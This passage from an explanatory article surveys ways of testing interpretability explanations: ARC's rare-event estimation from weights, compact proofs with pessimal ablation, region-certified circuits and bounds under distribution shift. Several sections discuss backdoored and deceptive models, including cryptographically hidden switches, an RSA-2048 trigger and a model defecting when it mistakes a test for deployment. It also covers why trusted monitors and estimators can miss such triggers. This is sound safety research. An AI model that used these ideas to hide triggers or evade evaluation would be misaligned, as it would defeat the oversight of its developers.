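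For a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers, ARC's researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights. They have not managed this for a 432-parameter network that handles ten numbers. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute, such as the largest number seen so far, but most of the others have too many strong connections to separate. Checking every region is no longer feasible either, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the network processes more numbers. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, even though the network is tiny compared with a language model.

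Depth is a problem for these calculations even when the weights are random, as ARC acknowledged when it announced a public contest to improve its algorithms. The contest's first main phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. *Predicting a network without running it*, a blog post by the contestant jamesrahenry, reports that the leading published methods relied on carefully chosen samples. One team found that the usual layer-by-layer formulas would have placed only about fifth even if every approximation had been replaced by the exact value. *A technique census of Phase 1*, another participant's review, describes cumulant methods as uncompetitive at that depth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, the depth at which sampling began to outperform the formulas rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024. The second phase uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, according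 to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, so by that measure it should suit calculation better.

Real inputs are another obstacle, because nobody can write down a formula for the text that users send to a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning the input distribution from samples while analysing the network through its weights. Its reasoning is that training has optimised the network to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the data in that way. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan.

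### Switches that someone has to point out

ARC hopes to extend its results from random to trained networks one training step at a time. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the inductive step, from each network to the next, is much harder. One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The random-network calculation could then start from that distribution. In a stronger version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm monitors training and produces the advice in at most a constant multiple of the training time.

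An evaluator who studies only the finished network may miss a hidden mechanism, which is a reason to watch training too. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of it reveals anything beyond its output for each input. If someone hid a gated component in a network's weights this way, an evaluator could have every weight and still be unable to find it. Hilton accepts that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a planted switch, and that the advice might have to identify it. Someone who trained the network could perhaps extract that advice from a record of training, but an outside auditor given only the finished weights has no such record.

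Nobody has yet carried out the full plan on a realistic case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice. Until ARC does, an estimate calculated from a trained network's weights could be far too low without warning, because the calculation approximates what it leaves out without proving a limit on it.

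## Proving a bound by assuming the worst of unexplained parts

While the estimators in the previous section approximate the unexplained parts of a network, a proof assumes that those parts do as much damage as possible. The resulting bound may be far too pessimistic, but the network can never perform worse than it.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the term pessimal ablation for replacing an unexplained component's output with whichever possible value makes the network perform worst. The evaluator works out the range of possible values from the weights, so it includes values that only a single unseen input would produce. The test therefore accounts for components that are inactive throughout the sample, which ordinary ablation can't reveal.

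An explanation that leaves out the gated component does badly on this test. When the component acts, it shifts the logits by more than 10 in favour of "John", while the right name leads by only 3.56 on average. An evaluator who doesn't know when the component acts has to assume that it acts on every sentence, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to nearly zero. The bound would be just as low if the component did act on every sentence. To raise the bound, the evaluator has to show from the weights that the component is inactive on most inputs, which means adding the component to the explanation.

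### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the approach on transformers small enough to check completely. Each receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, so there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. The transformers have one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and 32 activations per position. The researchers trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, which had an average accuracy of 0.9992 over all possible inputs.

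The explanation has two steps. First, the head pays more attention to larger numbers. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Second, the head copies the numbers it attends to into the output. If it attends fully to one number, that number's logit is about 22 above the average of the others. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

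The explanation treats two smaller effects as noise. The attention score depends slightly on a number's position in the sequence, and the last number also influences the logits directly, without passing through the head.

### Brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program never returns more than a network's true accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The second is a run of that program on one network's weights, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of operations in this run, and they shorten it by using what they know about the network.

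The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence, without using any such knowledge. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy. For sequences of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, the smaller numbers could draw attention away from 50. A mixture of 12 and 7 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone, so it is enough to check sequences such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. The program considers only the largest number, the last number, one other number and how often that other number occurs. There are 87,360 combinations of the three numbers, each with a few possible counts. For each case, the program assumes the most harmful order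 of the first three positions. The proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9531. The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that larger numbers get more attention. If the other numbers are far enough below the largest, they get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter. The program can then assume the most harmful small number for a whole group of sequences. If a sequence contains a number only slightly smaller than the largest, the program counts it as wrong, even though the network usually gets it right. In the network the researchers studied most closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9% of all sequences as wrong. The main sub-cubic proof takes about 2²¹ (2.1 million) operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.702.

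About half of that guarantee depends on a trick for adding worst cases, without which the bound drops to 0.349. Suppose one term is 5 or −5, depending on the largest number, and a second term is always its negative. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by averaging one term over everything the other doesn't depend on, then moving that average into the other term before taking any minimum. In the example, the two terms then cancel.

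Some proofs guarantee almost nothing about a network's accuracy. In one, the researchers approximated the last number's direct effect by its main pattern and bounded the remainder using only singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. This gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0.00000338, or about 57 right answers out of 16.8 million, although the networks get nearly all of them right. A tighter bound on the remainder raised the guaranteed accuracy to 0.633 with about the same amount of computation.

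| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) | Sequences that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 (exact) | about 13,000, all of them real errors |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | about 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | about 5 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | about 10.9 million |
| Sub-cubic, direct effect limited by singular values only | 2²¹ | 0.00000338 | all but about 57 |

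The shorter proofs become more useful as the number of inputs grows. For sequences of 20 numbers, of which there are about 10³⁶, the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4%.

### Two tests of the position term

Ordinary ablation and a proof treat small effects differently, as the position-dependent part of the attention score shows. When Gross and colleagues set this part to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. By the usual standard, this means the part plays no role, but an accuracy given to four decimal places can't reveal an effect on one sequence in a million, which here would be 17 sequences.

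The term is harder to drop from the cubic proof. Its program sorts the position effects and assumes the order that draws the most attention away from the largest number. The effects have an average size of about 0.31. If the term adds 0.31 to the score of the number just below the largest and subtracts 0.31 from the largest number's score, the largest number's lead shrinks from 1.24 to 0.62. It then gets only 1.9 times as much attention as the number just below it, instead of 3.4 times. If the worst order might lead to a wrong answer, the proof counts every order of those numbers as wrong. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy even if the network gets all of them right, but the guarantee also covers any order in which the term does real harm.

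### How small errors compound

Worst-case bounds become much looser when errors pass through several steps. Suppose each unit in a layer multiplies 100 values from the previous layer by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results, and each value contains an error of size 1. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total error is typically about 0.1 · √100 = 1. An evaluator who can't prove that they cancel has to assume that all 100 add up in the same direction, which gives 10. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 1, but the worst case is 1,000.

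Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single attention head. Most of the attention score comes from multiplying four matrices. After removing the main patterns from each matrix, the researchers needed to limit how much the remainder could change the difference between two numbers' scores. On the same scale, a difference of one between the numbers themselves changes the score by about 7. For one network, different methods gave these limits:

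| Method | Limit on the remainder's effect | Equivalent difference between two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and find the exact value | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices and use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply together the four matrices' largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Add up absolute values, one matrix after another | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply together the four matrices' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 | 390 |

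The true effect is about a quarter of a step, so the remainder can hardly ever change which number gets the most attention. With a limit of 97, the evaluator has to allow for the head preferring 40 over 50. A limit of 2,732 is useless, since the numbers differ by at most 63. Proofs that used the absolute-value method for the attention score guaranteed an average accuracy of 0.316, compared with 0.675 when the researchers first multiplied some of the matrices together.

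Multiplying the matrices solves the problem here but makes the proof longer. The alternative is to explain why the errors cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. A network might therefore be safe for a reason whose explanation is too long to use in a proof.

Another option is to change the network. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross mentions projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise until a proof becomes possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a paper on this by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross as forthcoming. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a gold standard for testing explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case assumptions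 with typical-case estimates, but these can miss a rare mechanism without warning, like the estimators in the previous section.

### What an accuracy bound leaves open

A guaranteed accuracy of 0.9531 allows about 787,000 wrong answers. A mechanism that acts on one sequence in a million would cause 17 of them, so more than 46,000 such mechanisms could exist without violating the bound.

To exclude even one of them, the bound would have to be above 0.999999. No valid bound can be that high for a network whose true accuracy is 0.9992. Average KL divergence has the same limitation. The gated component alone adds 0.00001 nats, so an evaluator could exclude it by proving the average is below 0.00001. But the published indirect-object circuit has an average of 0.59 nats even with matched donors, 59,000 times that threshold.

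For each group of sequences, the program either proves that the network is right on all of them or counts the whole group as wrong. A bound of 0.9531 for sequences of four numbers therefore comes with a list of sequences that the network certainly gets right, and a rare mechanism can cause errors only among the other 4.69%. An evaluator could find every error by running the network on those 787,000 sequences, which is about a twentieth of the runs that brute force needs. For sequences of 20 numbers, the unproven 11.6% is about 10³⁵ sequences, far too many to run.

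Gross and colleagues point out that because the checks are separate, the same checks can also bound the accuracy under any other distribution of valid inputs. The evaluator only has to give each group a new weight. But if an adversary chooses only sequences from groups that failed the check, the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

An invented addition to one of these networks shows how a bound responds to a rare mechanism. Suppose an extra component is silent unless the sequence begins with 3, 14, 15 and ends with a number of at least 47. This happens for 17 of the 16.8 million sequences, and the component then raises the logit for 0 by 100. The right answer normally leads by only about 22, so what the evaluator can prove depends on how much they know about the trigger:

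- If they know nothing about it, they have to assume that the component acts on every sequence, and they can guarantee almost nothing.
- If they prove that the component is silent unless the first number is 3, they have to give up only 262,144 sequences because of it. The guaranteed accuracy can then be as high as 0.984.
- If they prove the whole condition, they lose only the 17 sequences on which the component really acts.

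If someone has disguised the condition that triggers a mechanism in the weights, an estimate of the error rate could be too low. A valid lower bound on accuracy would stay near zero, making it obvious that part of the network is still unexplained.

### Testing rival explanations with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare explanations of the same networks. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who worked with Hilton.) They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer. Each network takes two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

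Their proof works in four steps.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Limit how much the differences between the real and the idealised network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

If the right answer leads by 8 in the idealised network, and the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 5, the real network must be right. If the differences could reduce the lead by 9, the pair counts as wrong. The idealised network treats all pairs symmetrically, so a single run gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs.

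Wu and colleagues proposed a new explanation that combined parts of two earlier ones. With it, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. These low bounds exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding. When they inspected the networks, they found that many departed from the explanation, for example because some of the neurons it requires were missing.

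Wu and colleagues also converted one of the earlier explanations into a proof, but the proof guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. The researchers who proposed that explanation had tested it by intervening on the network's activations. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results were in the same direction as before. So the interventions alone would not have revealed that the explanation was wrong.

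A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. The earlier explanation includes correct observations about individual neurons, and some of the worst-case assumptions in its proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because it can't result from a lucky choice of inputs.

Wu and colleagues also describe a related result by Yip and others for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Yip's group found that the hidden units approximate an integral, and used this finding to compute error bounds in linear time.

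### Circuits verified over whole regions

The proofs above cover every possible input but allow failures on some of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead gives guarantees that hold at every point, but only within small regions. In it, Hadad, Katz and Bassan join a network and its circuit into one larger network that takes a single input and returns both outputs. They then run a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole region and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. If the verifier proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the circuit is certified for that region.

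To find a small circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time by setting its output to zero. They make a removal permanent only if the verifier can certify the remaining circuit over regions around three sample images. The regions contain every image that differs from one of the three by at most 0.001 to 0.015 per pixel, depending on the task. For comparison, the researchers built other circuits with the same procedure but checked them only on the three images themselves.

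| Task | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

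Finding a circuit from samples took less than a second on average. Most of these circuits matched the network on the sample images but could fail on almost identical ones. Adding a few more parts usually removed every such failure.

Larger regions require larger circuits. When the researchers let each pixel of a handwritten digit change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits held over the region. The certified circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they explained little about which parts of the network matter.

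The researchers also certified patching-robust circuits, which must keep working when their removed parts take any values that arise within a region. This is close to pessimal ablation, but the region limits how bad the values can be. On the small photographs, only 46.4% of circuits found with zero ablation and 33.3% of those found with mean ablation passed this test. Finding a certified circuit took about 90 minutes.

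The regions would have to span the whole input distribution to rule out the gated component, because its trigger could be anywhere. The verifier probably can't cover that much, because exact verification is NP-hard, which means the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Even in these tests, the researchers stopped each check after 45 seconds, which left 1% to 5% of the sampled circuits in the table's comparison without a verdict.

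## From a small estimated probability to a claim about every input

An estimate that a network fails on one input in a billion applies only to the input distribution used to make it. Real users may send different inputs, and an adversary needs only one input that causes a failure. The estimate's usefulness under a new distribution depends on how much more likely that distribution makes any single input.

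### How far a change in inputs can raise a risk

Let D be the distribution behind the estimate and D′ the distribution that the network meets later. Suppose no input is more than R times as likely under D′ as under D. Then for any event E,

Pr under D′ of E = Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ R · D(x) = R · Pr under D of E,

with both sums running over the inputs that produce E. The event can be a harmful output, or a disagreement between a network and its explanation that exceeds a tolerance. If its probability is one in a billion under D and R is a million, its probability under D′ is at most one in a thousand.

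The same reasoning works for an average KL divergence because KL divergence is never negative, but the result is rarely useful. If R is one million, the published indirect-object circuit's average of 0.59 nats could rise to 590,000 nats.

The limit is often pessimistic. The event's probability is multiplied by the average of D′(x)/D(x) over the triggering inputs, weighted by their probability under D. This average reaches R only if the triggers become more common by as large a factor as any input does. That would happen with Hilton's imagined model triggered by the year 2032, because text dated 2032 is both the trigger and the text that becomes common. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger has to allow for such a coincidence.

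R also grows quickly with the length of the input. If 1,000 independent tokens each become at most 1% more likely, R can be as high as 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, about 21,000. If each becomes at most twice as likely, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹. If an evaluator can prove from the weights that the event depends on only two of the tokens, they can ignore the other 998, which lowers the limit in the second case to 2², or 4.

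The guarantee is weaker against an adversary. Suppose D draws ten tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,262, the size in Wu and Hilton's transformers. Each of the roughly 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible inputs then has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. If the adversary can fix one token, R is 48,262, and a failure rate of one in a billion could rise to about one in 21,000. If the adversary can fix two, R is 2.3 billion, and the failure rate could be as high as 100%.

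An adversary who picks the whole input can make the event certain by choosing one that triggers it. To rule out every triggering input, the evaluator would therefore have to show that the event's probability under D is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. A single triggering input would contribute that much, so any smaller probability must be zero. The rarest targets in the benchmark that Parulekar and Liu used are about 38 orders of magnitude more likely than this threshold. Even if an estimate of one in a billion were correct, about 7 × 10³⁷ inputs could still trigger the event.

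### Wrong estimates and correct but insufficient ones

A catastrophic input can exist despite a small estimated probability, either because the estimate is wrong or because even a correct estimate doesn't rule the input out. Work on one of these problems doesn't solve the other.

An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how wrong an estimate can be. Two successive layers of a network compute the same complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the network then checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time and can't track the function treats the answers as two independent coin tosses, so it estimates that they match on half of all inputs. With 20 such functions, it would estimate that all 20 pairs match on about one input in a million.

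Sampling would expose that mistake immediately. But suppose a harmful mechanism acts only when all 20 matches occur and the input also contains a word that appears in one input in a million. The true rate is one in a million, and the estimate is about one in a trillion. If conditions change and R is one million, the evaluator expects at most one failure in a million inputs, but the network might fail on every input.

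The rule of three gives ordinary sampling a guaranteed margin at a stated confidence. Importance sampling has a guaranteed margin only if the evaluator knows how large the importance weights can get, and that margin is usually too loose to help. QLD and GA-AMLS have no guaranteed margin. Calculations from the weights of a trained network have none either, because the theorem for random MLPs limits only the error averaged over random weights.

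A proof does not have this problem, but it can still leave room for a catastrophic input. A proven accuracy of 0.9531 allows for one, and so does a correct probability estimate of one in a billion. Only a guarantee that holds for each input can rule one out, and only among the inputs it covers. For example, Gross and colleagues proved their networks right on certain groups of sequences, and a verifier certified circuits over small regions around sample images.

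In the example with ten tokens, even an estimate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ would not rule out a triggering input. The Center describes a function that is equally likely to output 0 on all N inputs or to output 1 on exactly one of them, and it is computationally hard to find out which. The sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1 is 1/(2N). For the ten-token inputs, that is 7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the threshold even though there is a 50% chance that the function has a triggering input. To rule out triggers with this threshold, someone must prove that the true probability is below it.

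### Writing a distribution wide enough to contain the trigger

No estimate can account for a trigger that has zero probability under the distribution it uses. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give a nonzero probability to any input the network could receive in deployment. The evaluator would then estimate how often the network does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from this distribution. This could work even if triggers are much too rare to sample, because a good enough estimator would not have to draw one.

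Widening the set of inputs can help even with plain sampling. Suppose the gated component responds only to an object that the indirect-object dataset lacks. If the evaluator fills the object slot with a random token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the component acts on one sentence in 50,257, and about 150,000 samples have a 95% chance of including one. But most of the new sentences are nonsense, so the circuit may disagree with the network on many of them for uninteresting reasons. Widening further, to arbitrary text, would test the circuit on inputs outside its task.

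The Alignment Research Center has a few rough ideas for building wide distributions. One is to add noise to the training data. In the limit, this gives the uniform distribution, which includes every trigger but makes realistic text extremely rare. Another is to have AI systems rewrite training inputs or invent new ones. Such a system, like a red team, defines a distribution that an estimator could analyse.

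If an evaluator widens the input distribution by using a mixture, it is easy to calculate how much weaker the bound becomes for each scenario. Suppose the evaluator describes 1,000 future scenarios, writes a distribution for each, and gives them equal weight. Any input is then at most 1,000 times as likely under one of these scenarios as under the mixture. A probability of one in a billion under the mixture therefore implies a probability of at most one in a million under each described scenario, but it gives no bound for scenarios that were left out.

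The estimate may not have to be accurate. The Center argues that catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless model will almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive model will take one deliberately whenever it mistakes a test for a real situation. Suppose an attack takes 20 specific steps, and a harmless model takes each by accident with probability 1%. Its chance of carrying out the attack is 10⁻⁴⁰. If a deceptive model mistakes a test for a real situation once in a trillion tests, its chance is 10⁻¹². Estimates that were wrong by a factor of 10 billion in either direction could still be used to distinguish the two models.

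This requires a reliable definition of catastrophe that a model can't meet by accident. The Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each proposed action, with extra time and permission to question the stronger model. But if the stronger model can identify harmful actions that the weaker one can never recognise, it can take them while its estimated risk stays low. False alarms are also a problem if they are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes. Testing an explanation avoids both difficulties because a program can directly measure disagreement between two outputs.

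Developers could also train against the estimate. In the scheme ARC describes, one process adjusts the input distribution to raise the probability of catastrophe while another adjusts the model to lower it. Sampling would rarely produce a catastrophe for either process to learn from. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, seeing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating their probabilities separately would take about 3 million in total.

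### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theoretical research from October 2023 to January 2025 and came away sceptical of the agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Several of the objections concern the probabilities of rare events.

The first is that real inputs have correlations that the model's weights don't contain. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. Treating the properties as independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or one in 125 billion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. If a prompt with one of the properties had a one-in-ten chance of having both of the others, the real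 rate would be one in 50,000, which is 2.5 million times higher. Studying the weights could not reveal this correlation, because it depends on the people writing the prompts.

Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can write suitable distributions. All, or at least some, of the samples would have to look realistic to a capable model. Whoever writes the distribution would have to guess what kind of situation might trigger the misbehaviour without being able to name an input that does.

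Some triggers have a negligible probability under any distribution that people could write in advance. Matolcsi's example, which comes from ARC's founder Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number. Checking a proposed factorisation is easy, but finding the factors is extremely hard. Matolcsi expects that computers will eventually be powerful enough to find them, and the model would then act. A tester who fills a prompt with random 1,024-bit numbers has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of hitting a factor per attempt, so even a perfect estimator would return a probability of about that size. The harmless model above had a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, so the deliberate plan would add a negligible amount to the total, and training against the estimate would be unlikely to remove the plan.

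Matolcsi worries most that good estimates may not be possible at all. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, replies with at least 100 words that end in a particular threat. A story could reach that ending in so many ways that Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could add them up, and if the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there. An unreliable estimate is a dangerous training target, because training can lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors without removing the behaviour.

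Matolcsi raised this worry in 2025, and it still applies to trained language models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* later succeeded with rare probabilities, but only for networks with random weights. The search that Eshra and colleagues used for very long answers relies on gradual progress, and an exact closing sentence allows much less gradual progress than length does.

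### Replies from ARC

ARC answers the problem of correlations by arguing that an estimate needs to account only for information that the model itself represents. If a model's plan depends on an event that the model predicts will happen, that prediction must be represented somewhere in its computation, and an estimator that took it into account would not treat the event's probability as negligible. The model can't base a plan on a correlation between two properties of a prompt unless it represents that correlation.

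Matolcsi considers this position reasonable but points out that the estimate would be of little use for predicting ordinary failures, because a model that misbehaves by accident has no information about how often users will trigger the misbehavior. For a scheming model, the relevant number is the model's own belief about when its signal will come. Extracting a belief that a model would rather hide is the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC had not solved.

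A researcher who had returned to ARC gave an updated answer in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC aims to learn from samples roughly the facts about the input distribution that the model could have learned in training. It now wants to explain everything else from the model's computation, including how much losing its queen lowers a chess model's chance of beating a given opponent. The researcher feels good about the plan for the data, but ARC has not tested it.

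Letting a generative model define the input distribution makes the question fully formal. A participant in the same discussion objected that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the generator learned from real data and the evaluator would have to explain it as well.

Hilton replies to the objection about writing distributions that one can describe a distribution by a condition without being able to sample from it, as with the inputs whose hash begins with a long row of zeros. For Christiano's example, the condition could be "inputs that contain two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048". Every input in that distribution contains the trigger, so its probability of 10⁻³⁰⁸ under random numbers no longer matters. This solves the problem of the small probability, but someone has to think of factoring first. The approach also requires an estimator that can work out what the network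 would do on such inputs without seeing one, and nobody has built such an estimator for a trained language model.

Knowing how training produced the network could reveal conditions that nobody thought of. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. Suppose the formula has 100 requirements, each involving three yes-or-no variables and failing for one of their eight combinations. If someone chose the formula at random, the average probability that an input satisfies it is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. That is a fair estimate even though checking the actual formula may be infeasible. But if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low. In an extreme case, setting one variable to "yes" would satisfy every requirement, so half of all inputs would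 be triggers.

Anyone who read the formula would notice that extreme case, but they might miss subtler patterns. This is partly why ARC plans to collect advice during training. Cryptographic results show that testing cannot efficiently find some planted behaviours.

These replies don't remove every objection. The Center concedes that its ideas for wide distributions will not catch all deceptive models, since a model might misbehave only on an input that the testers can't construct. Another ARC researcher, commenting under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, named small estimates getting lost in the noise as one of the three objections that seemed most serious.

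ARC's other idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would avoid this problem. It would check each input as it arrives and flag any on which the network's good performance has an unusual cause, so nobody would need to assign the trigger a probability in advance. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

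### Which methods would notice the gated component

The table assumes, as before, that the component lies outside the explanation, acts on one input in a million and adds 10 nats when it does. Noticing the component means getting some warning that the explanation is incomplete, even if the trigger remains unknown. A wider input distribution can help any method that uses samples if it makes the trigger more common.

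| Method | Would it notice? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average faithfulness score | Practically never | About 116 billion samples, and a known average for the network without the component |
| Worst-scoring inputs | Yes | The sample contains a trigger, which takes about 3 million independent inputs for a 95% chance |
| Adversarially chosen donors | Yes | The pool contains a trigger, which takes about 3 million donors for a 95% chance |
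| Extrapolation from the largest scores | No | If the sample happens to contain a trigger, that input's own score is the warning |
| Importance sampling | Sometimes | The signal that guides the search rises as an input gets closer to the trigger |
| Gaussian Logit Difference, QLD and GA-AMLS | Not from final activations while the component is silent | The evaluator records the parts of the trigger separately, each part appears in the sample, and the method models their dependence correctly |
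| Calculation from the weights | Possibly | The calculation captures the structure behind the trigger, which researchers have managed only in random or very small networks |
| Proof by pessimal ablation | Yes, as a very low bound, though looseness elsewhere in the proof can also cause one | The network is small enough for the proof |
| Circuit certified over a region | Yes, because certification fails | The region contains a trigger, and the verifier finishes |
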